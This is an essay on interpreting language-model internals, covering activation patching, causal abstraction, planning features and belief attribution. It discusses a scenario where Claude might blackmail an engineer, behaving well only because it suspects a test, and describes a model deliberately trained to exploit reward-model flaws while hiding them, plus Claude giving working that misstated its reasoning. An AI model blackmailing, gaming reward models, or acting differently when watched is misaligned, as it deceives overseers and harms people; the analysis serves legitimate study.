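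Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might use either of two algorithms:

Algorithm 1: S = a + b, then output S + c
Algorithm 2: T = b + c, then output a + T

Both algorithms always give the right total, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses. The input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and a second input, (4, 5, 9), gives 18. If Algorithm 1 runs on the first input but S is set to its value for the second, which is 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If Algorithm 2 runs on the first input but T is set to its value for the second, which is 14, the output is 1 + 14 = 15.

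Researchers can intervene on the network in the corresponding way by copying the value of an activation h from the run on the second input into the run on the first. This is called an interchange intervention.

| Network's output after the patch | What it suggests about h |
|---|---|
| 6 | It makes no difference here. |
| 12 | It plays the role of a + b. |
| 15 | It plays the role of b + c. |
| 18 | It determines the whole answer. |

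If h matches S perfectly, then for every pair of inputs x and x′,

network(x, with h set to its value for x′) = algorithm(x, with S set to its value for x′)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which this equation holds. Patching with only one pair may not distinguish the two algorithms. If the second input had been (4, 5, 6), both would have predicted 12.

### How a model tracks what characters believe

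Prakash and colleagues proposed that language models answer questions about their stories with an algorithm that resembles looking things up in an index:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and the container that go with that drink.
3. When the question names a character and a container, the model uses their marks to find out whether the right drink is the first or the second. They call this the binding lookback.
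4. It uses that mark to retrieve the drink itself. This is the answer lookback.

They built their stories from templates and lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 drinks or other contents. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, with only questions that the model answered correctly. The main results are for Llama 3 70B.

In the most informative experiment, the original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the answer to the question about Carla's cup was "coffee". In the other story, Carla came first and the answer was "tea", a drink the original story never mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second story into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the activation contained the drink. When they did it anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered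 "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The algorithm predicts this result because at those layers the copied activation stands for "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

The output "beer" is strong evidence because few other hypotheses would have predicted it. If the activation had already contained the answer, the model would have said "tea", and if it had been irrelevant, the model would have said "coffee".

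Other experiments added a sentence saying whether one character could see what the other was doing. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup, so the answer changes from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the activations for that sentence produced the change between layers 10 and 23, and patching those for the question and answer produced it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places at once did. Prakash and colleagues think that the model stores a copy of the same mark in both places and that the two copies have to match. Researchers who patched only one place at a time would have missed the information in these layers.

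Experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B gave similar results. Preliminary evidence also suggests that Llama 3 70B uses the same mechanism for BigToM, an existing set of questions about true and false beliefs. However, the parts of the activations that carried the information differed significantly between the two sets of stories. So the algorithm seems to apply more widely than any one mapping from activations to its variables, even within a single model.

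These experiments concern how a model represents characters' beliefs, and they don't show that the model has beliefs of its own. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and the model need not share that belief. In the main set of stories, a character is either right about a drink or has no belief about it, so the model never has to represent a false belief. The closest thing to the model's own belief would be a judgment that Carla believes her cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the model would use such a judgment for anything besides answering the question, and they warn against taking their results as evidence of human-like cognition.

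Their results also show how much the content of an activation can depend on the rest of the run. The last token's activation at layer 40 led to the answer "tea" in its own run and "beer" in the other. Someone who had studied only the first run might have called this activation the model's representation of Carla's belief about the tea. In Shoemaker's terms, it was at most the core realiser of that representation, because it needed a background that included the activations at the word "tea", where the model later looked up the answer.

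### A claim about the model's own beliefs

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) claim to have found beliefs that belong to the models, and to have shown that these beliefs causally drive the models' actions. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions along with misleading claims, for instance that the BBC says New York is the capital of France. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer. They counted the answer as the action and, in this example, the model's representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

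To measure how strong each belief was, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", at the position of the x, and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, the activation counted as encoding Paris. A belief's score was the proportion of activations that encoded it, and they subtracted the score of the false answer from that of the true one. The medians for four kinds of prompt were:

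| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, with an order to treat the user's claims as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

For the causal test, the researchers took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the model's activations while it reasoned. They also ran the test on a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to. They counted an intervention as a success if it moved the model's relative preference between the two answers in the intended direction, even if the final answer stayed the same. Across both models and tasks, the intervention succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

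Whether this is evidence about beliefs depends on how one defines belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as "latent concept representations" that emerge in response to an input. But Paris is a concept, not a proposition. Perhaps, in the context of the question, a representation of Paris amounts to the thought that the capital of France is Paris. However, the same representation would also be active if the model were thinking that the answer is not Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues hope to reduce such cases by averaging over all of the model's reasoning.

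The table suggests a more serious problem. The instruction to treat the user as authoritative lowered the scores more than the false statement alone did, so by their definition it strengthened the model's belief in the false answer. It is more natural to say that the model was following instructions. A pupil who has to use an answer key full of mistakes will think a great deal about the wrong answers and write them down without believing them. The measure doesn't distinguish this kind of acceptance from belief. Mentioning the false answer also affected the scores, though much less than asserting it did.

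Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues appeal to functionalism to defend their definition, because these representations guide the model's behaviour. But suppositions and orders guide behaviour too. Strengthening a representation of New York would probably make the model more likely to say "New York" whether it believed the claim, supposed it, or just had the city in mind. The intervention would be better evidence of belief if it also changed what the model did with the information, such as by making it plan a trip to the French parliament through an American airport. They have shown that how strongly a model represents a possible answer while it reasons affects how likely it is to give that answer.

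### What one successful patch proves

Suppose researchers take an activation from a run where Claude read a more realistic version of the blackmail scenario. They copy it into the original run, and Claude now threatens the engineer. What have they learned?

If the researchers kept Claude's random choices the same when they replaced the activation, they know that Claude would have made a threat in that run with the replacement activation. This is a causal claim about a single case, and they need no other runs to establish it. Nobody can do the same for a human decision, since we can't put someone back in the same state and change one thing.

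But they wanted to know whether the activation was Claude's suspicion of a test. Let h be the original activation and h′ the one that replaced it. The argument would have to be:

1. Replacing h with h′ changed Claude's reply from harmless to threatening.
2. The relevant difference between h and h′ is that h realised a suspicion of a test and h′ did not.
3. So the suspicion of a test was what kept the reply harmless.

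The patch establishes only the first premise. The more realistic prompt may also have been longer, made the engineer less sympathetic, or been less like a short story, and h′ might reflect all these differences. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers need more pairs of prompts, such as two equally realistic prompts, only one of which openly announces a test. They also need to copy in unrelated activations, because a strange enough activation might disrupt the reply regardless of what it represented.

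Patching a smaller part of an activation doesn't remove the need for evidence from other runs. Prakash and colleagues narrowed their patches to parts of activations, but they chose the parts with a filter fitted on 80 pairs of stories and checked on another 80. Similarly, in the Othello experiments, changing a square in a single position could not show whether the network represented "black" or "yours".

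A patch that doesn't change the model's output is also hard to interpret. The activation may be irrelevant, or the model may have the same information somewhere else, as when Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers replaced its representation of the language. The patch may also have changed only one of two states that have to match.

An intervention can reduce how much evidence researchers need from other runs, but it does not remove the need for it. A few pairs of prompts on which the rival readings predict different answers are more useful than a thousand pairs that all differ in the same three ways. Prakash and colleagues' result with "beer" was so informative because the rival readings predicted different answers on their pairs. But the first drink in the story was always the first character's drink, so that experiment alone can't show whether the activation stood for "the first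 drink" or "the first character's drink".

### Many explanations of one small network

Even if researchers tested every possible input, more than one explanation might pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that a or b is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether a is 1 without b or b is 1 without a.

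In the first of two methods, researchers looked for every part of the network that could still compute the right answers after they deleted everything else. They found 85 such parts, which they call circuits. For each circuit, they listed every way of reading its units as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with the units' activations. This produced 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

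The second method starts from an algorithm and looks for units that match its variables under interchange interventions. Only two algorithms were tried on this network, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The figures for the first method are underestimates, because checking the largest circuits would have taken too long.

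The same unit can be read in more than one way. For example, if a unit's activation is a + b, it is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "a or b" if any activation above 0.5 counts as "yes", but "a and b" if only activations above 1.5 count.

The first method doesn't determine which states perform the computation, because it found 85 circuits, or what those states represent, because each circuit has many interpretations. The second method left both the algorithm and its location ambiguous.

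The number of circuits is less worrying than it looks, because Méloux and colleagues found them by deleting the rest of the network. This identifies parts that can compute the answer alone, which may not be the parts that produced it in the intact network. The same argument does not apply to the second method, interchange interventions, which leaves the rest of the network in place.

These were also very small networks with very simple tasks, which give explanations few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They accept that language models might not have the same problem,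 but they think anyone who believes they don't should explain why.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

To match an algorithm's variable to a network, researchers don't have to use individual units. They can first describe an activation with a new set of numbers, replace some of those numbers with values from another run, and then convert the result back into an activation. The rule for converting an activation h into the new numbers is called an alignment map. If it is φ, the patched activation is

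h_patched = φ⁻¹(the numbers φ(h), with some of them replaced)

Most researchers use linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes of activation space. This makes sense if models represent things along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, causal abstraction tells us nothing. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

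- The possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

The result covers interventions that use values which some input would actually produce, and these are the ones researchers normally use.

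The result holds, roughly, because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and select an activation that makes the network produce that answer. This is a more elaborate version of calculating s as h · p in the toy network and then concluding that p = s · h.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used the same name-completion task as Sun and Toneva, on Pythia models of different sizes. A powerful non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In a model that began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, the most powerful map they tried fitted almost perfectly at every stage. The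 fit of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely, and approached perfect only once training was complete.

These maps also passed tests on sentences that Sutter and colleagues had not used to train them, as long as the names had appeared in training. When the test sentences contained only new names, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model handled names in general. An identification therefore has to be tested on new runs that differ from the old ones in ways that would expose a map that had merely memorised its examples.

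This problem affects both which state has a content and which content it has, since a flexible enough map could find any variable at any layer. Allowing only linear maps might miss things that some models seem to represent non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps but can't justify this formally. A reasonable compromise is to allow a more complicated map only if it also works for unfamiliar inputs and fails on networks that can't do the task.

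### The patching illusion

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described a problem with linear maps that they called an interpretability illusion. When researchers patch an activation along one direction, the model may respond as expected, but only because the patch has activated a dormant pathway.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. The first, x, is +1 when p is true and −1 when p is false, but nothing later in the network uses it. A positive y would push the network towards the answer it gives when p is true, but y is always 0 in ordinary runs. The network's response to p in those runs therefore depends on something outside this activation.

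Now take a run where p is false, with activation (−1, 0), and one where p is true, with activation (1, 0). Patch the first from the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The position along this direction is x + y, so the patch has to raise it from −1 to +1 without changing anything at right angles to it:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Since y is now 1, the network's output moves towards the answer it gives when p is true. In the original runs, x had no effect on the output and y never varied, so the network did not use this direction to represent p in either run, even though the experiment seems to show that it does. Copying the whole activation can expose this mistake. Doing so gives (1, 0), which has no effect, and it would be odd if copying part of an activation mattered when copying all of it did not.

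According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in Wu and colleagues' 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues was that an explanation found by such methods can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. Wu and colleagues are right that this is often all researchers need. If someone wants to make a model stop suspecting tests, it doesn't matter much whether the model was already using the direction they push along.

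It does matter if the question is what Claude believed in the original blackmail run, before anyone intervened. A direction that had no effect in that run can't have realised a suspicion that kept Claude from making a threat. The illusion mainly concerns which state to pick. In the example, x does carry information about p, so researchers who said the activation contained this information would be correct. They would be wrong only about whether the network used it.

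### Whether a true identification has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues are not sure that there has to be one correct explanation of how a network works, although most people who offer such explanations seem to assume there is. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

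Whether non-uniqueness threatens a claim like "this activation realised the suspicion" depends on how the alternatives differ. Some overlap almost completely. Mount Kilimanjaro has no exact boundary with the plain, so many slightly different regions could equally well be called the mountain, but it is still true that people climb it. Similarly, researchers might be unable to say whether the suspicion was one activation or that activation plus its neighbour, but it could still be true that the suspicion was there and not at the other end of the prompt.

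In other cases the alternatives are separate states with the same content, just as a company may keep records of the same sale in two offices. If Claude had two copies of its suspicion, each could realise it, though neither would be the only realiser. It would be hard to say which copy was responsible for the harmless reply, because removing either might change nothing.

A state is difficult to identify with a belief when it fits two different contents. If an activation fits "this is a test" and "this is a story" equally well, it might be a suspicion of a test, but nobody would know. Choosing the simplest explanation may not help, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even for their small networks. Testing the state in more varied ways is more useful, because the number of explanations fell when the networks had more to do, and a model can use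 a belief for many purposes. Researchers could check whether the same activation also affects what Claude says when asked if the engineer is real, or whether Claude warns him.

Researchers would have to rule out only the alternatives that anyone had reason to suspect. A doctor diagnosing measles, for example, has to exclude other illnesses that cause a similar rash, but not every possible illness. For the blackmail run, researchers would have to exclude at least the possibilities that the state represented Claude noticing that the text resembled fiction, or accepting for the sake of the task that the engineer was invented. They could do that with other runs of the same version of Claude on similar prompts, without a mapping that also worked for Llama or the next version of Claude.

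## Whether a state can be identified as an intention

Even if researchers showed that Claude suspected a test in the blackmail run, they wouldn't yet know what it was trying to do. It may have behaved well to pass the test, or it may have had no such aim and would have behaved well anyway. The first explanation attributes an intention to the model as well as a belief.

### Intention, belief, desire and prediction

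Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, explains the difference between believing and intending in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*Iwan Williams*). If the fridge is empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should give up that belief, but someone who intends to put beer in it should go to the shop. Philosophers say that beliefs have a descriptive function and intentions a directive one.

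Desires also lead people to change things, but they often conflict, as when someone wants to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight. Forming an intention settles which desire to act on. Williams relies heavily on Michael Bratman, who emphasised what an intention does between the decision and the action. If you intend to go on holiday next summer, you have to buy tickets, you turn down invitations for the same week, and you don't reconsider the plan every morning.

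Predictions are harder to tell apart from intentions. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man buys margarine. The man's mistake is in his shopping, while the detective's is in his list. A language model's representation of a word it hasn't written yet could be like either list. The model is first trained to predict other people's text, and when it reads the first line of someone else's poem, it might expect a certain rhyme without intending anything.

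Some philosophers hold that intentions are a kind of belief. Schwenkler and Berislav Marušić argued that it makes sense to book a hotel for a conference only if you believe you will be there. If intentions are beliefs, they must differ from forecasts in some other way, perhaps because people form them by deciding what to do rather than by weighing evidence about what will happen.

### Planning a rhyme

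*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It might have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it might have picked the rhyme first and written the line to lead up to it.

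To find out, they built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million "features", which often have a recognisable meaning and are each active on few inputs. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated their findings from it as hypotheses and tested them by intervening on Claude itself. They had expected Claude to improvise the second line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had started writing it.

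Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, which made Claude write a line that led up to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

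The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

The published examples show the limits of this planning. With "green" inserted, Claude followed the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. A poet planning to end on "green" would notice that it defeated the purpose of planning the last word. In another example, inserting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

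Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to other models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Adding a vector at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second and some of the words leading up to it. The researchers mostly changed the target from one family of rhymes to another, such as words ending in "-ight", so the models could be planning for a sound before they select a particular word.

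### Function vectors

The other states that Williams considers represent tasks. If a model reads several pairs of opposites and then the word "up", it will usually answer "down", although nobody has told it what the task is. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector for each of more than 40 such tasks:

1. They ran a model on many prompts for one task and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
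2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer had a pattern, and inserted the averaged outputs one head at a time. They kept the heads that did the most, across all the tasks, to bring back the right answer.
3. They added up the averaged outputs of those heads for each task.

If A is the set of heads they kept and āⱼ(t) is the average output of head j on task t, the function vector is

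v(t) = the sum of āⱼ(t) over every head j in A

For GPT-J, A contained only 10 of the model's 448 heads. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to the model's activations at the last token of a new prompt. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, such as giving opposites, naming capital cities and translating into French:

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
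| GPT-J, one word and no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, one word and no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, examples with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

They tested only words that the model got right when it was given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vectors can trigger. The vectors had the most effect in the early and middle layers and much less in late ones. This suggests that they start a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than simply making certain words more likely.

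The same vectors work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', it gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. However, the researchers kept adding the vector as the model wrote each new word, so the result doesn't show that the model would have kept to the task by itself. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 paper, gives a reason to doubt that it would. The paper reports that effective function vectors tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, so a model may work out the task afresh each time it needs it. It also reports that function vectors did not transfer to prompts without examples in Gemma 3 models.

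### Five marks of intention

Williams lists five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions and asks whether either kind of state has them. He doesn't claim that the five define intention.

| Mark | What it means | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to bring about what it represents. | Some evidence, but it depends on what counts as a function. |
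| Distant content | It can concern something that is still some way off. | Fairly strong evidence. |
| Abstraction | There can be many ways to satisfy it. | Fairly strong evidence. |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration. | The weakest point. |
| Planning | It leads to suitable means and rules out conflicting plans. | Fairly strong evidence, mostly from the rhymes. |

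According to Friedman and Duede, the evidence covers content at least ten tokens ahead, which is much less distant than retirement is for someone planning it. The evidence for abstraction is better. A function vector for opposites applies to any word that has an opposite, and Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude for the same task that work across languages. When they replaced these with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave synonyms in French and Chinese too, although they had to add the new features at six times their usual strength.

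Both kinds of state direct what a model does in the sense that they cause it. But many philosophers think that a thing's function also depends on why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In the first stage of training, a model predicts existing text and writes nothing itself. Training may therefore have favoured a state because it improved predictions, and its power to steer the model's own writing would then be a side effect. Later training, however, often scores what the model writes. Williams concludes that some models may have states with a directive function in this stricter sense while others don't. A state might also be directive only while the model is writing, and descriptive while it reads a prompt.

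The rhymes are some evidence of planning because features for the sound activate features for suitable words, which then influence the rest of the line. This resembles reasoning from an end to a means. But a person's intentions should also fit together, and nobody has shown that a planned rhyme constrains anything beyond its own couplet. That matters if, as Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation and Agency*, an AI system needs some unity of purpose to be an agent.

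### Commitment and fallback plans

Williams doubts that "rabbit" and "habit" show commitment, because both were active at the line break and both influenced what Claude wrote. In that respect they look more like competing desires than like an intention, which should have settled which word to use. He leaves open that some other state settles this, but he suspects the problem goes deeper, because these models always have many features active at once and may need only to lean towards an outcome.

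He also points out that the software usually picks each word at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model completes the same first line a thousand times. Its activations at the line break should be the same each time, because no random choice has affected them yet. If some lines end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", nothing at the line break can have settled which word would come. This argument is sound, but ending on the same word every time wouldn't show that the model had settled on it at the line break. For the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues had the software take the most probable word at every step. Claude should therefore write "rabbit" every time, but that setting doesn't make the model any more committed to the word.

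Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind, and that it can affect how they carry out Plan A. For example, a traveller may choose an early train so that she can still catch a bus if the train is cancelled. She is committed to taking the train, even though the bus influenced her choice. So Claude could have been committed to "rabbit" even though "habit" influenced the line.

Someone can intend to do one thing and have another as a fallback, but they need a reason to switch. A traveller who will take the train or the bus depending on a coin toss hasn't decided between them. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write towards "habit", which would happen if "habit" was a fallback but also if Claude had never settled on either word. A better test would leave those features alone and give Claude a reason to avoid "rabbit", perhaps by telling it halfway through the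 line not to mention animals. If Claude intends to write "rabbit", it should change course when given that reason, but not just because a phrase is slightly awkward.

### Whether one run can show commitment

If someone gives up smoking and nobody offers him a cigarette all week, we can't tell from that week how committed he was, because commitment is partly a matter of what a person would do if something got in the way. Similarly, we can't tell from a single line ending in "rabbit" how committed Claude was to that word, since Claude may have met no obstacle.

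Even the claim that a state is directive seems to depend on more than a single occurrence of an outcome. Ward (2026) argues that calling a state a directive representation is useful because it helps explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary. If a state led to "rabbit" only when every other word in the line was the same, it would be a cause of "rabbit", but we would have little reason to call it a plan.

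With a language model, researchers can vary the conditions without moving to a different case. They can save the model's state at the line break, make it write a few unexpected words, and see whether it steers the line back towards "rabbit". They can repeat this hundreds of times from the same state. Lindsey and colleagues already sampled 500 lines for some of their interventions, although those interventions changed the plan rather than obstructing it.

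Such a test would provide only a very narrow regularity. It would cover the ways one line could continue from one state, so it could support the claim that this state was an intention to write "rabbit" even if planning worked differently in the next poem. The researchers would still need other texts to recognise the features as "rabbit". They would also need to distinguish an intention from a confident forecast. After an unexpected word, the model should expect a different ending if the state was only a forecast, but if it was an intention, the model should change its next words so that the line could still end as planned.

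### Ascribing hidden aims

Developers and safety researchers are usually more concerned with aims that a model doesn't mention. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for making a decision, and use this definition to infer models' intentions from their behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues describe two cases where the evidence also includes internal states.

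In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. Inside the model, the researchers found features that divided the user's answer by 5. When they changed the user's answer, Claude's working consistently led to the new one.

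Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The internal evidence and the behaviour both support the claim that Claude worked backwards, and both count against its written reasoning as an account of what it did. But neither shows why Claude worked backwards, which may have been to please the user or because it couldn't do the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for flattery might be involved, but their method couldn't show why Claude used the hint.

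In the other case, Marks and colleagues had deliberately given a model a hidden aim. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented reports about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for poems followed by a verse about the poem. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also became more likely to exploit flaws it had not been trained to exploit, including others from the reports and new ones described in its prompt.

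Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 requests without the conversational format. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability that the model would add an extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In an answer about law schools, the share of samples in which the model went on to recommend calling the police fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it recommended voting fell from 56% to 0%.

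The feature would be weak evidence of an aim by itself, because it represents some facts about reward models and can be active when a model merely reads about them. Since it was active in every conversation, it also looks more like part of a standing policy than like a decision the model made on one occasion. The model's exploitation of flaws it had never practised exploiting is better evidence, because we wouldn't expect that from a model with a fixed set of habits. The interventions connect this pattern to particular internal states. Attributing an intention to the model also relies on knowing how Marks and colleagues trained it, but not on anything it said about its motives.

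One action can still have more than one source. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence on this answer came from a direct association between recipes and chocolate, which its training had rewarded, and only a little came through the features for the flaws. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the association and the apparent aim affected the answer.

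As far as anyone knows, nobody gave Claude the aim of passing tests, so the researchers studying the blackmail run would have less evidence. They could still check whether Claude adapts its behaviour to what it believes about the testers. Telling Claude that the testers would reward some other behaviour should change what it does if it behaved well in order to pass, but not if it simply wouldn't blackmail anybody.

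## Whether the evidence fixes one interpretation

Claude's harmless reply in the blackmail run makes sense if Claude thought it was in a test and wanted to pass, but also, equally, if it thought the engineer was real and didn't want to hurt him. We can infer what someone believes from an action only by assuming something about what they want, and vice versa. So before researchers can say that an activation realised Claude's belief that it was in a test, they need a reason to prefer the first explanation to the second.

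### Radical interpretation

In a 1973 paper, Davidson considered the hardest version of this problem, which he called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts with no idea of what someone believes, wants or means. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) points out that she shares no language with the speaker and has no translator, so she can't ask for explanations. Her evidence is the speaker's behavior, including which sentences he accepts, and what is going on around him when he accepts them. For example, if he accepts a certain sentence only when it is raining, the sentence may mean that it is raining.

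Lewis replied the following year with a version of the problem that allows more evidence. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that happens in his brain. He stated the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

Chalmers adds a version for AI systems that starts from computational facts. For a neural network, these include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he also allows relevant facts about its environment. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, because nobody could know that much about a person's brain. Developers know nearly all the corresponding facts about their models, but they still need a method for inferring beliefs from them.

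### One pattern of choices, two sets of beliefs

Suppose a colleague offers a doctor a series of bets on whether a patient has kidney disease. She wins g points if he has it and loses one point if he doesn't. If she thinks the probability is p and cares only about points, she should accept a bet when

p · g > 1 − p

The doctor accepts every bet where g is more than 4 and declines every bet where it is less. She should choose this way if p is 0.2. But she may dislike profiting from a patient's illness, so that a point won is worth a quarter as much to her as a point lost. She should then accept when p · g/4 > 1 − p, so the same choices fit a probability of 0.5 exactly as well.

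The same thing can happen with any set of probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability that someone gives to situation s, and let u(a, s) be how much they value the result of doing a in that situation. According to standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the action for which p(s) · u(a, s), added up over all the situations, is highest. Now take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero. Since

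p(s) · u(a, s) = q(s) · [(p(s)/q(s)) · u(a, s)]

someone with the probabilities q and the values in square brackets would make all the same choices. An interpreter could watch these choices for ever without learning which probabilities were the person's own.

Interpreters therefore rely on further assumptions. Davidson assumes that people are mostly right and consistent, which is known as the principle of charity. Lewis's version is that Karl should believe what someone with his evidence ought to believe, and want what someone with his life would reasonably want. If the doctor knows that a fifth of patients like this one have kidney disease, charity favours 0.2.

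The same beliefs and desires should also make sense of her other decisions. Suppose she will screen the patient only if missing a case would be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary test. That again fits a probability of 0.2, because someone who thought the probability was 0.5 would screen him if missing a case was even slightly worse. We could keep the other interpretation by adding that she dislikes screening as well as betting, but there is no independent evidence for that dislike.

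The principle of charity is less useful in Claude's case because both interpretations make Claude reasonable. It is reasonable to suspect a test when the scenario is in fact staged, and also reasonable to believe the prompt. Wanting to pass a test and wanting not to hurt someone are both ordinary desires.

### The indeterminacy argument

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine argued that some of these choices have no right answer. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since nobody sees one without the other. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would first need to know which of the speakers' words means "same". By changing her translation of that word too, she could make either translation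 of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit all the possible evidence, and that no further fact would then determine which was correct.

Davidson accepted a form of this conclusion and applied it to beliefs as well as words, because what someone believes when he sincerely says "gavagai" depends on what the word means. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, uses the argument against the thought log that Chalmers proposed:

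1. An agent has whatever beliefs and desires would best make rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation.
2. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may do this equally well.
3. In that case, the agent has no unique sequence of beliefs and desires for a log to record.
4. So what the log contains will depend on choices that the interpreter has already made.

If this is true of Claude, the claim "this activation realised the belief that this is a test" could be correct on one interpretation and incorrect on another equally good one. The state could not then be identified with a single belief. It might still be a mental event, since every good interpretation might treat it as a judgment of some kind. Davidson could accept both indeterminacy and token identity, because his argument for identity only requires an event to have some mental description.

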